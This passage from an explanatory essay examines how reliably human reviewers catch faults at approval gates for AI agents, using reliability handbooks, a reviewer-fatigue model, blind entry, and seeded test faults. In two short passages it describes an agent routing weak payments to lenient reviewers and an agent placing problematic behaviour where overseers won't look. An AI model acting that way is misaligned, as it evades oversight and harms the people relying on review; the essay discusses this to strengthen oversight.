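Engineers who assess nuclear power plants need such frequencies, because they have to estimate the chance of an accident. A standard source is a handbook that Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, first issued as a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For routine checking with a checklist or written procedure, it assumes that a checker misses 10% of errors. It also gives formulas for the chance that one action fails when the action before it has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP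 Using Experimental Data*, show that these are all versions of a single formula (THERP is the name of the handbook's method):

P(second fails | first fails) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the second action's failure rate when nothing influences it, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook uses five values of a. Suppose two accountants check each payment, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones when working independently.

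| Dependence | a | Second misses a fault that the first missed | Both miss, out of 1,000 faulty payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | about 15 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | about 23 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

The number of faulty payments that get past both accountants varies tenfold depending on which row the analyst chooses, although nothing in the pipeline has changed. Swain and Guttmann admit that they have no set rules for telling the three middle levels apart, but they offer guidelines. Dependence tends to be higher when two actions are close together in time and space, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. They advise an analyst in doubt to choose the higher level.

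These guidelines can miss dependence that comes from shared difficulty. In Anthropic's tester study, the testers and the classifier judged the same commands separately, so an analyst might well have rated them as nearly independent. But the testers refused dangerous commands much less often when the classifier had missed them, and the counts imply that a was about 0.62, which is above the value for "high" dependence. An analyst using the same guidelines would probably have given Citibank's approver a lower rating for dependence on the maker than the checker, although the approver shared the maker's mistaken belief.

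The values of a have a weak basis too. Yang and Park write that the values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The 1980 draft does justify them, but mainly on the grounds that they led to believable answers. Swain and Guttmann had tried placing low dependence a quarter of the way from zero to complete, but dropped this because the combined failure rate then rose too sharply between the first two levels. On that scale, the second accountant would miss 32.5% of the errors the first one missed at the "low" level, instead of 14.5%. Swain and Guttmann called their values interim and told analysts to use real data wherever they had any.

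Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from experiments in which students operated a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, but they rest on very small counts. For one pair, the estimate was 20% because five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second. If one more of the five had failed the second, the estimate would have been 40%. Each pair also consisted of two actions by the same student, so the results may not apply to one person checking another's work. The NRC presented a newer model in 2021 that describes how the failure of one action changes the conditions for the next, but according to Yang and Park the field still relies on the old formulas.

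The 10% miss rate is also uncertain. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of industrial inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. The inspectors in those studies caught between 30% and 90% of defects, so a 10% miss rate is at the favourable end of that range. Swain and Guttmann argue that checking in a nuclear plant is less passive than factory inspection and that the checker usually knows what to look for. A reviewer at an approval gate often has neither advantage. The inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1% or less), when they inspected passively and when each item could have several kinds of defect. All three conditions can apply to an accountant who reviews an agent's payments.

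Swain and Guttmann were sceptical about adding more checkers. They cite an experiment in which experienced inspectors found 45% of defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two, or about 75% in total. Three independent inspections would have found about 83%. The inspectors knew it was an experiment and treated it as a challenge. For routine plant work, Swain and Guttmann therefore assume in their handbook that a second checker misses half of what the first one missed, and they do not count a third.

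These estimates apply only to checks that people actually carry out. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque (turning force) for a part and then watch the assembler apply it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be, and the assembler watched the inspector instead of the meter on the wrench until the inspector said it was fine. Done properly, the check should have caught 90% of errors, but Swain and Guttmann judged it equivalent to no check. An analyst who relied on the written procedure would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

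### A reviewer who tires

The handbook's formulas use a fixed failure rate, but the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer of coding agents whose reliability depends on how many actions they have had to review:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the probability of catching a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to the capacity. Each further review then costs two percentage points, until reliability reaches 20% and stays there. For a capacity of 25:

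| Reviews so far | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 0.5 |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 0.2 |

In Turan's system, software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It sends actions that score at or above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the others run. A high threshold lets more of the dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many harmless actions that they miss more of the dangerous ones.

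Turan ran a simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions. Most were hard cases, and 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous. No human reviewer took part. For each capacity, the table gives the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
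| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating about two-thirds of the actions let less danger through than escalating all of them. When all 125 are escalated, the reviewer's reliability reaches its minimum at the 65th action, with 60 left to review. At the best escalation rate, the reviewer sees only 80 actions, so fewer dangerous ones arrive when the reviewer is worn out.

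Most of this result comes from the assumed formula. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who had to judge all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones by the formula alone, close to the 57% in the simulation. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people.

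The advice reverses if the reviewer is assumed to be always right. Turan counts a penalty of 50 for letting a catastrophic action run and 1 for a false alarm, and finds that escalating almost all of the same actions gives the lowest total penalty for such a reviewer. The formula also doesn't account for rest. If five fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 each took 25 of the 125 actions, they would catch every dangerous one, and escalating everything would again be best. The optimum of 64% therefore applies to one person working through one long queue, and a company could remove it by hiring more people.

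People in two studies refused far fewer bad actions than Turan's curve predicts. The testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer in Turan's model starts at 100% and never drops below 20%, which is still above the testers' early rate. Participants in Yan's experiment judged at most 18 actions. With a capacity of 25, the formula predicts that they would catch every bad one, but those who judged all 18 refused only about 60% of the bad ones.

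With the testers' rates, the choice of threshold matters much less. If a reviewer catches between 5% and 17% of dangerous actions, escalating everything lets between 83% and 95% through. No other threshold can bring that share below 83%, because every action the software doesn't escalate runs. A company with such reviewers should work out why they miss so much before it adjusts how much they see.

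Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and defends only the shape of the curve, in which safety improves with more escalation up to a point and then gets worse. But that shape holds only if the reviewer's attention falls steeply enough as reviews increase to outweigh what the extra reviews catch. If a reviewer caught a steady 13.6% of dangerous actions, however many actions they had already reviewed, each extra escalation could only help.

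It is also somewhat unclear which actions count as dangerous. Turan had an LLM label the same 125 actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. It labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role, while 42 were safe by Turan's own labels. By the pragmatic standard, many of the actions labeled dangerous that got through were ordinary work.

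### Reviewers with goals and strategies

So far the reviewer has had one job and done it well or badly. De Giacomo and colleagues instead give each participant a goal and a strategy, which is a function from everything that has happened in the run to the participant's next action. They note that the participants can be people as well as software. A strategy σᵢ guarantees participant i's goal Gᵢ if

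play(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, σₑ) ∈ Gᵢ for every σ₋ᵢ in Θᵢ and every permitted σₑ

Here "play" is the run that all the strategies together produce. σ₋ᵢ stands for the other participants' strategies, σₑ for the environment's, and Θᵢ for the set of strategies that participant i assumes the others will choose from. If someone uses a strategy outside Θᵢ, the guarantee no longer applies.

In the travel expense process, the traveller's behaviour depends on what they assume about the other participants. A traveller who assumes that the manager denies every internal request can be sure of approval only by always marking claims as customer-facing. If the traveller assumes only that everyone pursues their own goal as well as they can, poorly documented claims go to the manager instead, because the expense handler would probably deny them. An agent that drafted payments and reasoned in the same way might send its weakest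 cases to whichever reviewer seemed most likely to approve them. A reviewer's past behaviour could then affect which cases they receive, and a fixed catch rate doesn't account for this.

The model also permits rubber-stamping. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a set of strategies that achieves all the participants' goals while the manager approves every internal request, including the poorly documented ones. This satisfies the manager's goal, which is only to reach some decision.

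A modeller could set a stricter goal, such as rejecting every payment whose account number differs from the invoice. De Giacomo and colleagues show how a monitor can detect that a participant has left their permitted set of strategies and identify the action responsible. If the accountant approved a mismatched payment, the monitor would report it, but only if the run already records the mismatch as a fact, in which case ordinary code could have blocked the payment without asking anyone. For faults that only a person can recognise, the monitor has nothing to compare the approval with, so the assumption about the accountant remains untested.

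### When the catch rate is unknown or changes

A conditional guarantee is still useful for working out how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose 20 faulty payments arrive each year and the company can tolerate an average of four getting through. The accountant then has to catch at least 80% of them, and someone can test whether they do. If the accountant catches only 13.6%, like the testers, about 17 get through. The graph, the approval rule and the proof are the same in both cases, so rechecking the proof won't reveal the difference.

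Even a measured catch rate can go out of date. The accountant may take on more work, or a replacement may know less about the suppliers. Improving the agent can also lower the rate, because inspectors tend to catch a smaller share of defects when defects are rare. Suppose the agent makes 200 faulty payments a year and the accountant catches 80%, so 40 get through. A better agent makes only 50, but the accountant has come to trust it and catches 40%, so 30 get through. Although the agent makes 75% fewer faulty payments, the number that get through falls by only 25%. A company that still assumed an 80% catch rate would expect only 10 to get through.

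When engineers change the pipeline's graph, the change appears in the code and they can run the proof again, but no code changes when an accountant starts to read less carefully. The company therefore needs to record when and under what conditions it measured a catch rate, and to measure it again when the agent, the workload or the staff change.

If nobody has measured the rate, the cautious choice is to set d to zero and see which guarantees remain. The pipeline still can't make a large payment without a recorded approval, and the payment must match what the accountant approved. If ordinary code also refuses any payment above 50,000, no single mistake can cost more than that, however inattentive the accountant is. A company that finds this worst case acceptable doesn't need to rely on the accountant's judgment. Otherwise, it should tighten the limits or obtain evidence of how much its reviewers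 catch.

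## Gates that demand evidence of judgment

A company can collect that evidence at the gate itself. Clicking "approve" takes the same effort whether or not the accountant has read the invoice. A more demanding gate would require something the accountant could hardly produce without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues list several such designs and recommend combining them, because they doubt any single one is enough.

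### Entering the answer first

Caro's blind entry is one such gate. She types the account number from the invoice before seeing the agent's draft. Nobody can guess a 20-digit account number, so a match is good evidence that somebody read the document.

Researchers who copy data from paper forms use a similar method called double entry. In the version that *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes, two people enter the data independently and a third resolves the discrepancies. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or a single unchecked entry. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry. Although the students were checking their own typing, not a machine's, the result is a strong reason to ask reviewers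 for an entry instead of the visual check they do at an ordinary approval gate.

Double entry finds more mistakes in some places than in others. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, it exposed errors in 0.02% to 2.12% of values across four field sites. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* concludes that blind double control is an avoidable cost. In that study, electronic filters for suspicious values found 11 mistakes in 416 recorded ages, while random rechecks found one in 800. A company could therefore reserve double entry for large payments and new suppliers.

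Asking Citibank's three reviewers to enter the total they expected would have been a check of the same kind, though nobody has tested it. A reviewer who calculated the total from the interest due, rather than copying it from the payment screen, would presumably have entered about $7.8 million, when some $902 million was queued for payment. The choice of question also matters, because all three would probably have given the same wrong answer if the gate had asked which fields had to contain the wash account.

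Entering an answer first helps less with harder decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept a machine's suggestion. One design made participants answer first, and another made them wait. Participants had to lower the carbohydrates in meals by replacing an ingredient, and the table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to replace.

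| | No AI | AI with a plain explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the designs also made people rely less on correct suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

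In a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 82% when they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and 85% when they saw the AI's first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 percentage points better. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. An approval gate is meant for cases where the agent is wrong, and an average over all cases is weak evidence about those.

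### Comparing two blind judgments

A company can also have a person and an AI decide separately and then compare their decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a second person breaks the tie if the two disagree. The paper simulates this using more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In the simulation, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice.

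When the AI was wrong, though, the blind method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. People who were given advice and disagreed with it kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The tiebreakers in the blind method rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47%, partly because people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases.

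Blind comparison is much better at catching errors in numbers than in verdicts, partly because a verdict has only two options. If the agent wrongly says "pay" and the accountant is also wrong, their answers match, whereas two people who misread a long account number will rarely misread it in the same way. When answers differ, a payment gate can hold the payment until someone has rechecked the documents, instead of settling the mismatch by majority vote.

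### Reasons, waiting times and plans

A gate that requires written reasons is easy to satisfy without thinking, since the agent that drafted the payment can also draft the reason. Asking for a specific fact, such as the quantity on the delivery note, is better than asking for an explanation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking pointed questions, such as which assumption an approval rests on, when the stakes are high.

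Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions like this on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest got no questions. Those asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference from people who got no questions wasn't significant. After adjusting for individual traits and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no questions. It is odd for an adjustment to reverse a result when the groups were similar to begin with, so the experiment gives neither kind of question firm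 support.

A minimum viewing time can't guarantee that the reviewer thinks about the decision. *To Trust or to Think* found that making people wait worked about as well as the other forcing designs, but disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds is different because the accountant can already see the proposed payment and can simply look at a phone. For 200 payments a day, the delay would also add up to 100 minutes. Review time is probably more useful as a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.

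Reviewing plans instead of single actions reduces the number of approval requests, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do. Someone who approves a plan to "pay this week's invoices" hasn't judged any particular payment, and the approval can't be bound to amounts the agent hasn't read yet.

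### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports measure security officers' attention directly with seeded faults, a practice called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer spots it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the practice. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

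Projection may also improve officers' performance. People often miss things they rarely see, and real bombs are very rare, so the fake ones give officers more to find and regular feedback. If seeded faults improve reviewers in the same way, the measured catch rate applies only while the company keeps seeding them.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 officers rated 600 images for realism, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some objects lay at strange angles or seemed to pass through other items. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The unrealistic share was 65% for threats the software placed among loose items in a tray, but 8% for those it placed in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how many real threats officers would catch. Officers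 who did better on projected threats also did better on a certification test, so the scores are more reliable for comparing officers than for estimating their true catch rate.

Undercover tests can give much worse results. Good Morning America reports that US screening failed 95% of the time to stop government testers from carrying weapons or explosive materials through. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint, not just the people reading X-ray images. The inspector general responsible for these audits told a US Senate committee that his office had carried out eight since 2004, and that the latest also covered automated target-recognition software (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). A company that seeds faults into its approval screen should occasionally test the whole process too, for example by mailing itself a fake invoice.

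For the invoice pipeline, the software would insert a few drafts with wrong account numbers. These must never reach the bank, even if the accountant approves them, and a process model can prove that:

□(seeded → ¬paid)

A second property is that the screen must not reveal whether a payment is a test. If a seeded payment and a real one have the same details, the accountant must see the same things before deciding on either. Like the rule that hid Ben's verdict from Caro, this property compares two runs.

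### Who checks the answer?

All these designs face a dilemma. Suppose the gate requires the reviewer to answer a question about each payment. If the system already has the right answer, it can check the agent's draft against that answer and doesn't seem to need the reviewer. If it doesn't have the right answer, it can't distinguish a careful answer from a careless one, so it can't certify that the reviewer judged the payment well.

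For many questions, the company doesn't need the reviewer. If the purchase order is in a database, code can compare its total with the draft's every time. The accountant can then concentrate on what the database doesn't record, such as whether the goods arrived in usable condition.

Blind comparison partly avoids this problem because it needs two separate answers rather than a known correct one. Suppose the agent misreads one account number in 500 and the accountant mistypes one in 200. If their errors are unrelated, both get it wrong once in 100,000 payments, and they produce the same wrong number even less often. A match is therefore strong evidence of what number is on the invoice. But if a fraudster put a false number there, the agent and the accountant will both copy it correctly. A match also doesn't show that the accountant considered whether the company owes the money. If the task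 is only to read a number, a second program might do it just as well. The accountant is most useful when the answer depends on information outside the system, as the expected total did at Citibank.

Seeded faults avoid the dilemma in a different way. The system has the right answer on record for a few payments, but the accountant doesn't know which ones. The accountant's score on those payments gives an estimate of how well they do on the rest. This certifies the accountant's general performance, not any particular sign-off. It replaces the premise that the reviewer has judged every approved action, which a company can't test, with a weaker one that it can: that the reviewer catches at least a certain share of faults of a certain kind.

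### What sixty caught faults establish

Suppose the accountant catches all of 60 seeded faults. If m is the true miss rate and each fault is an independent trial, the chance of such a run is

(1 − m)⁶⁰

A reviewer with a miss rate of m = 5% has about a 4.6% chance of a perfect score, and a higher miss rate lowers that chance. After a perfect score, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 5%. If 20 faulty payments of the same kind arrive in a year, a miss rate below 5% means that fewer than one gets through on average.

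Stronger claims need many more tests:

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Seeded faults needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At one seeded fault per working day, 60 faults take 12 weeks and 299 take more than a year. By then the agent or the accountant's workload may have changed. One miss in 60 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 7.7%. Requiring a perfect score would also fail many good reviewers, because someone who catches 98% of faults would still miss at least one of the 60 about 70% of the time. When a company tests many people, some may also pass by luck. If 20 accountants each miss 5% of faults, about one of them will get a perfect score.

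The result applies only to faults of the kind tested and to reviewers in the same state. If the 60 faults were all wrong account numbers, the company learns nothing about duplicate invoices. If they were 20 each of three kinds, the upper limit for each kind is about 14%. If the accountant saw them all before lunch, the company still doesn't know how many faults get through at five o'clock.

Seeded faults don't measure false alarms either, so the company also has to count how many good payments the accountant holds up.

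### Gaming, cost and questions without answers

Reviewers can learn to pass the test without doing the job. They may recognise the fake suppliers, warn each other, or copy an "expected" total from another window. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for performance evaluations. They suggest using missed faults to trigger a break or training, which would give accountants less reason to cheat than using them to decide bonuses.

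Good seeded faults are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems that review research papers, and its first planted errors were so basic that the systems found them immediately. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The equivalent in an accounts department would be a missing delivery note, which is probably harder to notice than a wrong digit. Agents also make mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could predict what its overseer won't inspect and keep its problematic behaviour there. A fixed set of test faults would be unlikely to cover such behaviour.

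The designs also take time. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Payments should need one far less often, because people copying a number agree more often than people judging whether a review is honest. But every hidden draft means more typing, and every seeded fault adds a payment that the accountant checks only as a test. A company with 200 large payments a day may find it cheaper to reduce the amount it can lose on any single payment.

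Some judgments have no single correct answer. Suppose a small supplier delivers late because of a flood, and the contract allows the company to withhold 4,800. Whether to pay anyway depends on how much the company values the relationship and what it thinks is fair. Two managers can disagree after careful thought, so disagreement doesn't show that either was careless. Nobody can plant a "wrong" answer as a test without first deciding which answer is right. For such decisions, a gate can check that the manager knew the relevant facts, such as the delivery date and the contract terms, but it can't score the decision.

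### Checklists and experiments

Regulators face the same choice between checking that a gate exists and measuring what reviewers do there. Langer and colleagues give examples of items a checklist for the AI Act might contain, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias. An auditor can tick these items quickly, but they don't show that the reviewer would catch a bad output. The alternative is an experiment in which reviewers oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and correctly override them.

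*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that traces an action from proposal to final effect. It checks whether the reviewer gets the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path, and whether a changed action needs a new approval. These checks mostly concern coverage and binding, which a process model can help verify. The author's own approval queue failed the audit, even though it was designed to reserve certain decisions for humans. The same work found only suggestive evidence that human gates are effective. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what reviewers detect, how well they intervene, and how much time and mental effort it takes, rather than only checking whether there is an approval button.

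Experiments are expensive and need people who know how to run them. Langer and colleagues point out that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test when the system or the staff change. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That seems to rely too much on the checklist, because a pipeline can clearly pass every item while its reviewers miss most faults. For irreversible actions, a company should test its reviewers even when the pipeline passes the whole checklist.

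There is still little official guidance on how to do this. When Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the European standards bodies were working on a trustworthiness framework, and an international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was in draft. By October 2026, the European bodies had published no standard on oversight. A company that seeds faults today must therefore choose its own faults, sample size and pass mark.
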